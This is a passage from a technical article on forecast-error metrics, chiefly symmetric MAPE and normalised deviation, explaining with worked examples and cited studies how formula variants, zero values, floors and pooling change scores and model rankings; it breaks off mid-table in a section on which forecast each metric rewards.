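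When no actual value or forecast is negative, the versions differ only by a constant factor. However, forecasts can be negative even when the data are all positive, as some were in the M3 competition. Hyndman could not reproduce the published M3 scores with any of the definitions. In *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, Hyndman and Koehler tested several simple methods on three real series, including Walt Disney's monthly stock returns, and found that SMAPE was sometimes negative, which makes no sense for a measure of absolute error.

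Older forms are still in use. *Time series model selection with a meta-learning approach* (2019) uses the 1993 version, which takes the absolute value of the sum. The *SMAPE* documentation page for permetrics, a Python metrics library, lists four variants because published definitions conflict. It attributes the version with separate absolute values to Armstrong in 1985, but Hyndman's history gives Armstrong's formula no absolute values in the denominator. A citation to Armstrong therefore doesn't settle which formula a paper used. In sktime, another Python library, the *mean_absolute_percentage_error* function measures its symmetric version relative to the sum of the absolute values.

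Two test inputs can show which SMAPE formula a program uses. Given a forecast of 0 and an actual value of 10, the program returns its multiplier, which is 1, 2, 100 or 200. A forecast of −10 for an actual value of 6 then shows how it handles signs.

### Forecasts that are too high and too low

SMAPE removed the asymmetry that Makridakis described. Swapping the actual value and the forecast doesn't change the score. For example, 100 and 150 score 50/250, or 0.20, whichever is the forecast. But two forecasts equally far from the same actual value get different scores. If the actual value is 100, a forecast of 150 scores 0.20 and a forecast of 50 scores 50/150, or 0.33.

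For a positive actual value y and an error of size d no larger than y, the scores are:

- forecast too high: d / (2y + d)
- forecast too low: d / (2y − d)

The error is the same, but a higher forecast makes the divisor larger. The table shows how the gap grows when the actual value is 100.

| Forecast | Absolute error | MAPE | SMAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 0.90 | 0.818 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.333 |
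| 90 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.053 |
| 110 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.048 |
| 150 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.200 |
| 200 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.333 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 9.00 | 0.818 |

When the actual value is 100, a forecast that is 10 too low has a SMAPE about 1.1 times that of a forecast that is 10 too high. The ratio is 1.67 for an error of 50 and 3 for an error of 100. Goodwin and Lawton (1999), in *On the asymmetry of the symmetric MAPE*, also criticised the measure as far from symmetric, particularly when the errors are large.

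SMAPE is symmetric in ratios. Forecasts of half and twice the actual value both score 0.333, and forecasts of a tenth and ten times the actual value both score 0.818. If r is the forecast divided by the actual value and both are positive, the score is |r − 1|/(r + 1), which is the same for r and 1/r. This suits quantities for which doubling and halving are equally bad mistakes. It usually doesn't suit stock orders, because ordering 100 units too many costs more than ordering 50 too many.

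The difference can lead an evaluator to pick the less accurate model. Suppose the actual value is always 100, one model always forecasts 70 and the other always forecasts 140. The errors are 30 and 40, but the SMAPEs are 0.176 and 0.167, so the model with the larger error scores better. *A Framework for Evaluating Epidemic Forecasts* (2017) concludes that SMAPE is significantly biased towards large forecasts. *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, states that forecasts too high and too low by the same amount contribute equally, but the formula it gives contradicts this.

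Hewamalage and colleagues mention that SMAPE's preference for high forecasts may be welcome where forecasting too low does more damage than forecasting too high. It could suit a hospital planning beds, but only by luck, because the formula fixes the size of the preference regardless of how much worse a shortage of beds is than a surplus. Hyndman finds the argument over symmetry unhelpful in general, since whether symmetry matters, and which kind, depends on the problem.

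Large over-forecasts are also hard to tell apart with SMAPE. For an actual value of 100, a forecast of 1,000 scores 0.818 and a forecast of 10,000 scores 0.980. The error is eleven times as large, but the score rises by only a fifth.

### When a larger error gets a better score

Goodwin and Lawton also found that, in some circumstances, SMAPE can fall as the absolute error grows. Whether this can happen as the forecast moves away from the actual value in one direction depends on the formula. In the table, the actual value stays at 100 while the forecast steadily decreases. The factors of 2 and 100 are left out so that only the divisors differ.

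| Forecast | Absolute error | Divisor abs(y) + abs(ŷ) | Divisor abs(y + ŷ) | Divisor y + ŷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −50 | 150 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| −90 | 190 | 1 | 19 | 19 |
| −100 | 200 | 1 | Division by zero | Division by zero |
| −150 | 250 | 1 | 5 | −5 |
| −300 | 400 | 1 | 2 | −2 |

With the 1993 formula (fourth column), the score grows without limit as the forecast approaches −100, then falls as the forecast drops further. A forecast of −300 scores better than one of −50, even though its error is more than twice as large. The formula of Armstrong and the M3 report (last column) is worse, because a forecast of −150 scores −5, which is better than the 0 for a perfect forecast. The relation between error and score is therefore non-monotonic for the formulas that add the actual value and the forecast before taking any absolute value, and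 only when the two have opposite signs.

The version with separate absolute values doesn't have this fault, because its score never falls as the forecast moves away from the actual value in one direction. A larger error can still score lower than a smaller one in the opposite direction, as it did for the forecasts of 70 and 140. Another weakness is that every forecast of 0 or below scores exactly 1, as the third column shows.

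### Actual values of zero

If the actual value is zero, the error equals the size of the forecast, and so does the divisor:

|0 − ŷ| / (|0| + |ŷ|) = |ŷ| / |ŷ| = 1

When the actual value is zero, any non-zero forecast gets the worst possible score, whether it is 0.001 or 1,000. If the forecast is also zero, the formula becomes 0/0, which is undefined, even though the forecast was perfect. Anyone computing SMAPE has to choose how to handle such time steps. The survey of loss functions lists as options leaving them out and adding a small number to the denominator, which turns 0/0 into 0.

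Suppose a shop sells a spare part on two days out of ten, five units each time. Model P forecasts 5 on the two sales days and 0.01 on the others, which is almost perfect. Model Q forecasts 5 every day. Model R always forecasts 0.

| Model | MAE (units) | SMAPE if 0/0 counts as 0 | SMAPE if 0/0 is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| P: almost perfect | 0.008 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Q: always 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
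| R: always 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

P and Q have the same SMAPE, although Q's average error is 500 times as large. R gets either by far the best score of the three or the worst possible score, depending on a convention that papers rarely mention. A shop that used the convention that favours R would choose a model that led it never to order the part.

If a share z of the actual values are zero and a model never forecasts exactly zero, its SMAPE cannot be lower than z. In this example z is 0.8, so at least 0.80 of the score comes from the number of days without sales, and the model's skill can affect only the rest. A SMAPE averaged over many slow-selling products would mostly reflect how often each one sells. The forecast that minimises SMAPE for such data is often zero, as discussed in the section on which forecast each metric rewards.

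### Wrong signs, small values and arbitrary zeros

A similar failure occurs when the forecast and the actual value have opposite signs. The distance between them then equals the sum of their absolute values, so SMAPE is 1 however close they are. Stock returns often cross zero. If a share gains 0.1% and the forecast was a loss of 0.1%, SMAPE is 1. If it gains 2% and the forecast was a gain of 10%, SMAPE is 8/12, or 0.67. The second forecast's error is 40 times larger, but it scores better because its sign is right.

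Values that are small but not zero cause a milder version of the problem. *Revisiting Day-ahead Electricity Price* (2024) prefers SMAPE to MAPE because electricity prices are sometimes close to zero, and SMAPE is the better of those two for such prices. If the price is €0.01 and the forecast €2.01, MAPE for that hour is 200, which can outweigh a month of good forecasts in the average, while SMAPE is 0.99.

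But SMAPE still gives cheap hours far more weight than expensive ones. A €2 error scores 0.50 when the price is €1 and the forecast €3, but 0.01 when the price is €100 and the forecast €102. According to the same paper, costs and profits in most electricity trading depend linearly on the price and on the forecast error. If so, a €2 error costs the trader the same in both hours, which is a reason to use MAE.

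SMAPE's problem near zero is worst when the zero point is arbitrary, as it is in Celsius. If the temperature is 1 °C and the forecast is 2 °C, SMAPE is 0.33, but it is only 0.002 for the same temperatures in kelvins. A forecast of 0 °C, also off by one degree, gives a SMAPE of 1 in Celsius.

### Putting a floor under the denominator

The best-known repair comes from a programmer named Suilin, who needed a version of SMAPE for training a neural network in a forecasting competition in 2017. Training works by following the slope of the error: the program changes the network's parameters slightly in whichever direction lowers it. Suilin's notes, *how it works*, explain that SMAPE is a step function when the actual value is zero. It is flat everywhere except at a forecast of zero, so training has no slope to follow. Suilin replaced the denominator with one that cannot become too small. On the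 0-to-1 scale, the term for one step is

|y − ŷ| / max(|y| + |ŷ| + 0.1, 0.6)

When the actual value and the forecast sum to less than 0.5, the program divides the error by 0.6. A pair of zeros therefore scores 0, and a forecast of 0.001 for an actual value of zero scores 0.002 instead of 1.

The floor works well for the spare part, where P scores 0.013, R 0.20 and Q 0.78, the same order as their MAEs. It only helps with small forecasts, though. When the actual value is zero, a forecast of 1 already scores 0.91, one of 10 scores 0.99 and one of 1,000 scores 0.9999. Someone planning production can still barely tell a surplus of 10 from a surplus of 1,000 by the score.

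The repair also makes SMAPE depend on the units of the data, which it was used to avoid, because 0.1 and 0.6 are fixed amounts in those units. Suppose a shop sells 0.2 kg of saffron and the forecast was 0.1 kg. Plain SMAPE is 0.33 in any unit. With the floor, the score is 0.1/0.6, or 0.17, in kilograms and 0.33 in grams. If a series of market shares and its forecasts always stay below 0.25, every divisor is 0.6 and the metric is MAE divided by 0.6.

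Hewamalage and colleagues object that one threshold cannot suit both a series that reaches 1,000 and one that stays between 0 and 1. They add that the metric has no theoretical foundation and that its statistical properties are unexplored. A floor equal to a fixed fraction of each series' average would make the score scale-invariant again, but scores would be comparable only if evaluators used the same fraction.

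The unit problem is less serious for counts, because they are whole numbers and nobody converts them into another unit. Researchers often use the floor on such data. *Recurrent Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (2019), a review with its own experiments, adopted it for data with values close to zero. So did *Designing a double deep reinforcement learning selection tool for resilient demand prediction* (2026), which trains a program to pick the best forecasting model for each day and tests it on daily sales of 200 grocery products and 200 snacks.

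That 2026 study shows how the floor can fail. Its last processing step rounds every forecast up to a whole number, so the actual value and the forecast sum either to 0 or to at least 1, and the floor has an effect only when both are zero. Rounding up also turns a sensible forecast of 0.01 on a day without sales into a forecast of 1. If the shop with the spare part did this, model P's MAE would rise from 0.008 to 0.8, still better than the 1 of model R, which always forecasts zero. But with the floor, P would score 0.73 and R 0.20, so the metric would rank R above P.

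The study's scores are also hard to convert to a 0-to-1 scale because it is unclear whether they include a factor of 2. The study gives the formula with a multiplier of 100% and a denominator of (|A| + |F|)/2, where A is the actual value and F the forecast, then describes replacing the denominator with Suilin's expression. Read literally, this drops the factor of 2, so the best method's 37.03 on the grocery data would convert to 0.37. If the researchers' code kept the factor, as Suilin's did, it would convert to 0.19.

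Smyl (2025), in *Sparse-Proof sMAPE*, proposed a newer repair for sparse series whose values and forecasts are never negative. It is also called msMAPE, an abbreviation Hewamalage and colleagues had already used for Suilin's variant, so "msMAPE" in a paper from 2025 or later could mean either metric.

### Leaving out the zeros

Another repair, used in some forecasting software, is to compute MAPE only over steps with a positive actual value. The chapter *Error measures* rejects this because it ignores the forecast whenever demand was zero. A company that made 1,000 units of a product nobody bought would see no error. The chapter adds that SMAPE is not much better, since it gives every non-zero forecast the same score at such steps.

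If the evaluator skips only the steps where both the actual value and the forecast are zero, the set of scored steps depends on the model's forecasts. Suppose a model forecasts the spare part perfectly on the two sales days, correctly forecasts zero on seven of the other eight days, and forecasts 1 on the last. Its only nonzero term is 1. If correct zeros count, the SMAPE is 1/10, or 0.10. If the evaluator skips them, only three days remain and the SMAPE is 0.33. A second model that forecasts 0.01 on every empty day would still be scored on all ten days, so the two models would be compared over different days.

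In a 2023 commentary, *How We Deal with Zero Actuals Has a Huge Impact*, the forecaster Stephan Kolassa writes that the way MAPE handles actual values of zero affects both the score and which forecast does best on it. He adds that the consequences of MAPE's known shortcomings are becoming more serious as forecasting evolves.

Kim and Kim introduced the mean arctangent absolute percentage error in 2016, which bounds MAPE by taking the arctangent of each absolute percentage error. It is easier to interpret than SMAPE because it divides only by the actual value. But when the actual value is zero, every non-zero forecast gets the maximum error of π/2, about 1.57, and a zero forecast still gives 0/0, so the metric shares SMAPE's main defect on sparse data.

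### Should forecasters still use SMAPE?

*Foresight*, a quarterly journal for forecasting practitioners, returned to symmetric MAPE with a special feature in its third issue of 2025. *Errors on Percentage Errors* (Hyndman, 2025) opened the feature with a history of the metric, Smyl followed with his version designed to handle sparse data, and Kolassa replied. *Know Your Errors!* (Kolassa, 2025) called for using artificial data to check which forecasts a metric scores well before relying on it. The spare part is a very small example of such a check, and it shows that SMAPE can give the better score to a model that never forecasts a sale.

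Kolassa's *The Symmetric Mean Absolute Percentage Error* (March 2026) collects the metric's shortcomings and concludes that it is "either unnecessary or dangerous; it should not be used." His main concern is low-volume and intermittent demand, where MAPE is undefined whenever an actual value is zero and SMAPE seems at first glance to solve the problem. Besides SMAPE's fixed score for a zero actual value, he notes that on count data it always rewards whole-number forecasts.

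The arithmetic supports his verdict that SMAPE is unnecessary. When values are well above zero and errors are modest, SMAPE is close to half of MAPE. For the office, MAPE is 0.247 and SMAPE is 0.12. In such cases MAPE gives much the same information and is easier to interpret. Apart from this factor of two, SMAPE differs substantially from MAPE only when errors are large relative to the data, and there it has the distortions described above.

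One reason to use SMAPE is that it is bounded. The neurobench benchmark uses it for predicting chaotic functions because rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic can send a forecast to infinity, according to its documentation page, *sMAPE*. A bounded score keeps one such failure from making the average over many series infinite. This is a good argument for that task, since the size of a runaway forecast means nothing. In a stockroom, however, a forecast a hundred times too high is much worse than one ten times too high, and the bound hides most of that difference.

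SMAPE is also used because it is familiar. The 2019 review calls it the most common measure in many forecasting competitions, and the 2026 demand study keeps it because percentages are easy to explain to managers. The second argument is weak. A forecast of twice the actual value is 100% too high, but its SMAPE is 67% in the version with a factor of 200 and 33% in the version with a factor of 100. Hyndman and Koehler criticised SMAPE in 2006 for being hard to interpret.

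SMAPE also has a theoretical defence. In *How to Estimate Forecasting Quality*, Kreinovich, Nguyen and Ouncharoen derive it and several similar measures from general considerations about systems. This can explain the formula's shape, but it does not change how the formula behaves when the actual value is zero.

Comparability with older competitions is the strongest practical argument. The M4 competition, the successor to M3, ranked methods by the overall weighted average (OWA):

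OWA = ½ × (model's SMAPE / Naive2's SMAPE + model's MASE / Naive2's MASE)

Naive2 is a simple benchmark that repeats the last value after adjusting for the season, and a score below 1 means that a method beats it overall. Dividing one SMAPE by another cancels any factor of 2 or 100, so the conflicting multipliers do not affect the score. *Echo State Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) still uses this score to evaluate a type of neural network. It notes that the organisers prepared the M4 data to exclude negative, zero and near-zero values, which removes most of SMAPE's problem near zero as long as the forecasts are not negative either. SMAPE still favours high forecasts, but MASE, which makes up half of the score, does not.

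For M3 the case is weaker. Hyndman argues on Hyndsight that SMAPE is only really useful for comparing a new method with the published M3 results, and that even this is unnecessary. The competitors' forecasts are available in the R package Mcomp, so a researcher can score old and new methods with any metric. Recomputing the scores is also safer than copying them from the M3 report, since Hyndman could not reproduce the published figures with any of the known formulas.

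## How does normalised deviation remove scale, and when does it break down?

Normalised deviation (ND) removes scale by dividing a model's total absolute error by the total of the actual values. A score of 0.20 means that the total absolute error is 20% of the total actual value. Because ND divides only once for the whole test set, individual values at or near zero don't distort it the way they distort SMAPE. However, ND is undefined when the total of the actual values is zero and unstable when that total is tiny. It is misleading when the total depends on an arbitrary zero point or when the level of the data changes during the test period.

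### MAE divided by the average value

Dividing both sums in the ND formula by the number of errors, n, turns the top into MAE and the bottom into the mean absolute actual value:

ND = Σ |yₜ − ŷₜ| / Σ |yₜ| = MAE / [(1/n) Σ |yₜ|]

For the office, this is 6 kWh divided by 30 kWh, or 0.20.

ND is also a weighted average of the percentage errors at each step, as Stephan Kolassa and Wolfgang Schütz explain in *Advantages of the MAD/Mean Ratio over the MAPE* (2007). If every actual value is positive, then

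ND = Σ wₜ × |yₜ − ŷₜ| / yₜ, where wₜ = yₜ / Σ y

Normalised deviation weights each step's percentage error by that step's share of the total. The office's first hour has a percentage error of 33% but accounts for only 8% of the electricity, so it adds 0.027 to the score. The fourth hour has a smaller percentage error, 22%, but adds 0.067 because it accounts for 30% of the electricity. MAPE, which weights all five hours equally, is 0.247.

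Companies often want this weighting. Rombouts, Ternes and Wilms (2024), in *Cross-Temporal Forecast Reconciliation at Digital Platforms with Machine Learning*, forecast orders for Stuart, a European delivery company. They say the metric is popular at such companies because it has no units, handles zeros and emphasises busy periods, when a bad forecast affects the most deliveries.

### One formula, many names

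The formula has at least six names. Rombouts and colleagues credit Hoover (2006) with the first, the MAD/Mean ratio. MAD stands for mean absolute deviation, another term for MAE. Business forecasters now mostly say WAPE or WMAPE.

Machine-learning researchers got the name "normalised deviation" (ND) from *High-dimensional Time Series Prediction with Missing Values* (2015), which forecasts many series at once. The paper introduced ND and a squared counterpart because the range of values differs between datasets. The sums run over every series and time step in the test data, so this version of ND is the pooled one.

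*DeepAR* (Salinas, Flunkert and Gasthaus, 2017) used both metrics to compare its model with matrix factorisation. The model is a neural network from Amazon that learns from many related series and predicts a probability distribution. ND was computed from the median of that distribution. The paper also reported a "0.5-risk", which has the same form as ND, so a paper that reports 0.5-risk is reporting ND under another name.

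Sen, Yu and Dhillon (2019) call the pooled formula "normalized absolute deviation" in *Think Globally, Act Locally* and mention that forecasters know it as WAPE. More recent papers often call it NMAE (normalised mean absolute error). *MG-TSD* (2024) uses this name and refers readers to the documentation of the forecasting library GluonTS for the definition. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (2025) also uses it, but its formula sums over the time steps of one series, so NMAE can differ from the pooled formula in what it sums over as well as in name.

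### The squared counterpart

Normalised root mean squared error (NRMSE) replaces MAE with RMSE and keeps the divisor:

NRMSE = RMSE / [(1/n) Σ |yₜ|]

For the office, NRMSE is 7.1/30, or 0.237. NRMSE is never lower than ND, because RMSE is never lower than MAE, and a large gap between them shows that a few big errors account for much of the total error. On a dataset of electricity customers, DeepAR had an ND of 0.07 and an NRMSE of 1.00. Its average absolute error was 7% of average consumption, but its RMSE was as large as average consumption, most likely because of large errors on a few very large customers. Matrix factorisation had an ND of 0.16 and an NRMSE of 1.15, so DeepAR's absolute error was less than half as large, but its RMSE was only 13% lower.

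The name NRMSE is less reliable than the name ND, because researchers divide RMSE by different things.

| Divisor of RMSE | Where it appears | Office score | Office score with 100 kWh added to every hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute actual value | DeepAR, *MG-TSD* | 0.237 | 0.055 |
| Root mean square of the actual values | *Diffusion Models for Time Series Forecasting* | 0.219 | 0.054 |
| Range (highest minus lowest value) | *Missingness-Aware Prior-Data Fitted Network for Irregular Clinical Time-Series* | 0.215 | 0.215 |

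The second row comes from *Diffusion Models for Time Series Forecasting* (2025), a survey. The third comes from *Missingness-Aware Prior-Data Fitted Network for Irregular Clinical Time-Series* (2026), which predicts 13 kinds of laboratory result for hospital patients. An advantage of dividing by the range is that an added constant doesn't change the score, but the range depends on only two values, so one extreme reading can make it many times larger. The study also reports MAE and RMSE separately for each laboratory test and doesn't average them across tests because the units differ.

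Putting the whole fraction under the square root can bring the units back. Hewamalage and colleagues list a related metric, WRMSPE, in this form, as √(Σ e² / Σ |y|), where e is the error. Only the numerator is in squared units, so the office scores 1.3 in kilowatt-hours and 41 in watt-hours. A scale-free version has to take the root of the mean squared error before dividing.

### On one test set, ND ranks models exactly as MAE does

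The denominator of ND contains only actual values, so it is the same for every model that forecasts the same data. Dividing every model's MAE by the same number doesn't change the models' ranking or the ratio between any two models' errors. If one model's MAE is 12% lower than another's, its pooled ND is also 12% lower. For the same reason, NRMSE ranks models as RMSE does.

Within a dataset, pooled ND has the same weakness as MAE. As Hewamalage and colleagues point out, dividing by a constant leaves the large series as dominant as before. Reporting both metrics on one dataset therefore gives no more evidence about which model is better than reporting either alone. ND does give readers a sense of how large the error is relative to the data, and they can compare it with scores from data in other units.

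The equivalence requires every model to be scored on the same test values, so it fails when one program drops some of the test windows, as several published forecasting programs do. It also fails in training. Sen and colleagues train one of their models with the ND formula as the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. Their algorithm computes the loss on a small batch of series and time steps at a time, dividing each batch's error by that batch's own total. An error of 10 units therefore changes the model more in a batch of slow-selling products than in a batch of best-sellers, whereas a loss based on MAE would treat the two alike.

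A symmetric variant, sWAPE, also loses the equivalence. Hewamalage and colleagues define it by adding the forecasts to the denominator, so higher forecasts increase the denominator. As with SMAPE, a constant forecast of 140 for an actual value of 100 scores better than one of 70, despite its larger absolute error.

### Pooled and averaged scores can disagree

For the shop ($1,000 a day) and the gumball machine ($1 a day) in the example, model X misses by $50 on the shop and $0.10 on the machine, while model Y misses by $45 and $0.90. An evaluator can divide the total error across both series by the total of their actual values, or compute an ND for each series and average the two.

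| Model | ND on the shop | ND on the gumball machine | Pooled ND | Average of the two NDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5.0% | 10% | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| Y | 4.5% | 90% | 4.6% | 47% |

Y wins on pooled ND and X wins on averaged ND, by a wide margin. Pooled ND is an average of the separate scores, weighted by each series' share of the total, and the shop's share is 99.9%. Y's very poor forecasts for the gumball machine therefore add less than a tenth of a percentage point to its pooled score.

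Pooled ND doesn't solve the currency problem either. If the analyst leaves the machine's takings in yen, pooled ND becomes 5.7% for X and 15.7% for Y, and the ranking changes as it did for MAE. The averaged scores stay the same.

Pooled ND suits a company that loses about the same amount on every unit of forecast error, such as the electricity supplier, which pays 20 cents for each kilowatt-hour of error. If the cost per unit differs between products, the textbook chapter *Error measures* suggests weights other than demand, such as a product's cost or profit margin.

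The averaged version suits a company for which every series matters on its own. Stuart divides London into 117 delivery areas and uses the forecast for each area to set couriers' pay. The busiest area, Romford, has about 20 times the volume of Westminster, so forecast errors in Westminster would have little effect on a pooled score. Rombouts and colleagues compute a score for each area and then average the scores.

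Kazemzadeh and Naderi (2026), in *Phorecaster 365*, recommend reporting both the average and the pooled score for pharmaceutical sales, since the average describes a typical series and the pooled score describes total error relative to total volume. They also caution planners that the best-selling medicine is not necessarily the most important one to keep in stock.

Averaging ND across series is more fragile, because a series with very low sales has a very small divisor. Suppose 99 products each have an ND of 0.20, and the hundredth sold one unit in the test period while its forecasts missed by 20 units in total. Its ND is 20, which raises the average from 0.20 to about 0.40. The median would still be 0.20.

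### A lower ND does not have to mean a better forecast

Normalised deviation removes the units of the data, but some series are still harder to forecast than others. In Rombouts and colleagues' results for London, the score falls from about 0.30 for half-hourly orders in a single delivery area to about 0.05 for daily orders across the city. Random ups and downs in different areas and hours partly cancel in the citywide daily total, so the lower score does not mean the models are six times as skilful for the city.

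For example, suppose each of 100 areas receives 4 orders per half-hour on average, and the orders arrive independently at random (a Poisson process). A forecaster who knows the true average and always forecasts 4 will still miss by about 1.6 orders on average, an ND of 0.39. For all 100 areas together, the same forecaster predicts 400 and misses by about 16, an ND of 0.04. Both forecasts are as good as possible. Comparing ND across datasets therefore shows how large the errors are relative to the quantity, but not which model is better at forecasting. To determine that, an evaluator has to compare each model with a simple forecast of the same data, as a later section explains.

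### Single zeros do no harm, but an empty test window does

A zero in the data adds nothing to the denominator of ND, and the absolute error at that step is added to the numerator. In the example of the spare part that sells five units on two days out of ten, total sales are 10. Model P, which is almost perfect, misses by 0.08 units in total and scores 0.008. Model Q, which forecasts 5 every day, misses by 40 and scores 4. Both had a SMAPE of 0.80. Model R, which always forecasts zero, scores 1, so ND correctly ranks it between P and Q. On other intermittent series, ND can give a better score to a forecast of zero than to more useful forecasts, for reasons covered in the next section.

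ND is undefined when every actual value in the test window is zero, because its denominator is then zero. This is more likely in a short window. If the spare part has an independent one-in-five chance of selling each day, a seven-day window has no sales about 21% of the time, and a 28-day window about 0.2% of the time.

Windows with very few sales also cause problems for ND. Suppose a model forecasts the long-run average of one unit on each of seven days. If there is one sale of five units that week, the absolute errors add up to 10 and ND is 2.0. If there are three such sales, the same forecast has absolute errors that add up to 16, but ND falls to 1.07.

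Evaluators handle empty windows in several ways:

- Some leave them out, but these are the windows in which any forecast above zero was too high, so the remaining scores hide part of the model's over-forecasting.
- Some set a minimum value for the denominator. Hewamalage and colleagues describe a metric of this kind, proposed by Wong in 2019, and object that it has the same drawbacks as the floor in Suilin's version of SMAPE.
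- Some divide by the average of the training data. A short intermittent series can have an average of zero there too, and a past jump in the level changes the score even when the forecasts and the test data are the same.
- Some pool the errors and actual values of many windows or products before dividing, which works unless nothing sold at all.

Pooling is the simplest fix if the evaluator accepts its weighting. Otherwise, it is sensible to follow Kazemzadeh and Naderi's advice to report how much of the data is affected by undefined scores and not to replace those scores with an arbitrary number.

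### What a score of 1 means

A forecast of zero at every step always has an ND of exactly 1, because its errors are the actual values themselves:

Σ |yₜ − 0| / Σ |yₜ| = 1

Forecasting zero everywhere gives an ND of 1, which is a very weak baseline for sales or electricity use. A model with an ND above 1 has larger total errors than that forecast. ND can't exceed 1 if every forecast lies between zero and the actual value, but it has no upper limit when forecasts are too high.

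An ND below 1 is much harder to achieve when the data are centred on zero, whether someone has subtracted the average or the values naturally fluctuate around zero, as share returns do. This is because a forecast of zero, which always has an ND of 1, is then a forecast of the average. Subtracting the average of 30 kWh from the office data raised the model's ND from 0.20 to 0.54, which means that its total error of 30 kWh is 54% of the 56 kWh total error of a constant 30 kWh forecast.

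ND can be read the same way on the standardised data in long-horizon benchmarks, where zero is the training average. If the test data resemble the training data and are normally distributed, predicting that average gives an MAE of about 0.80, so a standardised MAE of 0.40 corresponds to an ND of about 0.50.

The same forecast can have a very low or a much higher ND depending on whether it is scored on the level of a series or on its changes. Suppose a share index stands at about 5,000 and moves by 40 points on an average day. Repeating the previous day's value gives an ND of 40/5,000, or 0.008, on the level of the index. On the daily changes, this is equivalent to forecasting zero, which gives an ND of 1. A model with an ND of 0.01 on share prices may therefore be less accurate than repeating the previous day's price.

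Published formulas also differ in a way that matters for data centred on zero. The textbook chapter and Rombouts and colleagues divide by the sum of the actual values without taking absolute values first. This makes no difference for orders and gross sales, which are never negative. But for four daily price changes of +2, −1, +1 and −1.9, the sum is 0.1, while the sum of the absolute values is 5.9. A forecast of zero scores 59 with the first divisor and 1 with the second. If the last change had been −2.1, the first formula would give −61, which is lower than the 0 that a perfect forecast scores. The same problem can arise with net sales, which are negative when customers return more than they buy.

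### Adding a constant

If all values are positive and stay positive, adding a constant a to the actual values and the forecasts multiplies ND by

average value / (average value + a)

For the office's server room, the factor is 30/130, which reduces ND from 0.20 to 0.046. Adding a large enough constant can make any forecast's ND arbitrarily small. If the constant comes from an arbitrary choice of zero point, as with Celsius and kelvin, only comparisons between models on the same version of the data are valid.

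### Levels that change inside the test window

ND has one divisor for the whole window, so a change in the series at one time affects the weight of errors at every other time. Hewamalage and colleagues illustrate this with a break in the level of a series. Suppose two products each sell 100 units a day for ten days. For the next ten days, product A stays at 100 and product B drops to 20. Total sales are 2,000 for A and 1,200 for B. If both forecasts missed by 30 units on the third day, that miss adds 0.015 to A's ND and 0.025 to B's, although the sales and forecasts that day were identical. By contrast, in a series with a strong upward trend, high sales late in the window reduce the weight of earlier misses.

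A single extreme value can hide poor forecasts in the same way. Suppose a product sells 10 units a day for 29 days, and then a customer takes 710 units under a contract the forecaster knew about. The model forecasts the large order exactly but forecasts 5 units on each of the other days. Its errors total 145 and sales total 1,000, so ND is 0.145. Without the large order, ND would be 0.50, which describes the model's performance on ordinary days much better. Hewamalage and colleagues suggest leaving such outliers out of the divisor. They add that pooling the divisor over a whole dataset mostly avoids the problem, because one value in one series rarely changes the total by much.

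Rombouts and colleagues observed a level shift in real data from Manchester, their second city, which has 24 delivery areas. Orders in one area, Bolton Central, changed abruptly on June 14, 2023. The whole city had about 15 times as many orders as that area before the shift and about 250 times as many afterwards. For half-hourly forecasts, their best method before the shift was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Its average score across the areas rose from 0.32 to 0.80 in the month after the shift, then fell to 0.42. Its score for the whole city did not rise.

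Part of this increase reflects worse forecasts, since the models had learned from a busier period, but the shrinking divisor magnified it. If an area's orders fall to about a seventeenth of their old level and the forecasts stay where they were, its ND is about 16. One such area among 24 raises the average by more than 0.6, which exceeds the observed increase, so an average of 0.80 is compatible with ordinary forecasts in the other 23 areas. The researchers also computed MASE, which divides by errors from the training period. After the shift, the machine-learning methods' lead over the older methods was smaller on MASE than on ND.

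### ND and SMAPE case by case

The table shows how much a single time step adds to each score. The series has ten steps, and its absolute actual values add up to 1,000. The step adds one tenth of its ratio to SMAPE, and its absolute error divided by 1,000 to ND. The last row adds 1,000 to every actual value and forecast in a series with no negative values, which raises the total to 11,000.

| Case | Actual | Forecast | Added to SMAPE | Added to ND |
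|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero actual, correct forecast | 0 | 0 | Undefined (0/0) | 0 |
| Zero actual, small error | 0 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.001 |
| Zero actual, large error | 0 | 50 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| Small actual | 2 | 6 | 0.050 | 0.004 |
| Peak | 500 | 300 | 0.025 | 0.200 |
| Wrong sign | 1 | −1 | 0.100 | 0.002 |
| The same peak with a constant added | 1,500 | 1,300 | 0.007 | 0.018 |

The largest error, 200 units at the peak, adds the most to ND but one of the smallest amounts to SMAPE. An error of one unit on a day without sales adds four times as much to SMAPE as the peak error does. ND is the better metric for a company that pays for each unit it gets wrong. It is little help to a researcher who wants to know whether a model follows quiet periods as well as busy ones, though SMAPE is a poor substitute if the quiet periods include zeros.

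Extreme forecasts also affect the two metrics differently. SMAPE cannot exceed 1, so a single bad forecast adds at most 0.1 to the score of this ten-step series. ND has no upper limit, and a forecast of a million at one step would give an ND of about 1,000, however good the other nine forecasts were.

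## Which forecast does each metric reward?

A point forecast reduces a range of possible outcomes to one number, and the best number to report depends on the metric. The mean of the possible outcomes gives the lowest expected MSE, and the median gives the lowest expected MAE and ND. The best forecast for SMAPE is often a little above the median, but it can be zero for a series with many zeros. A forecaster who reports the mean can therefore have a higher MAE than someone who knows far less about the series.

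### A well-informed forecaster who loses

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009; published in a statistics journal in 2011) demonstrates this with a simulation of a volatile asset. Each day's value is the square of a random number drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and a variance, σ², that changes from day to day. The "statistician" knows each day's σ² in advance and forecasts it, because it is the mean of that day's value. The "optimist" always forecasts 5, and the "pessimist" always forecasts 0.05.

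The table gives their average errors over 100,000 days. The last row shows a forecaster who knows as much as the statistician but reports, for each metric, the number with the lowest expected error.

| Forecaster | MSE | MAE | MAPE | Absolute error divided by the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
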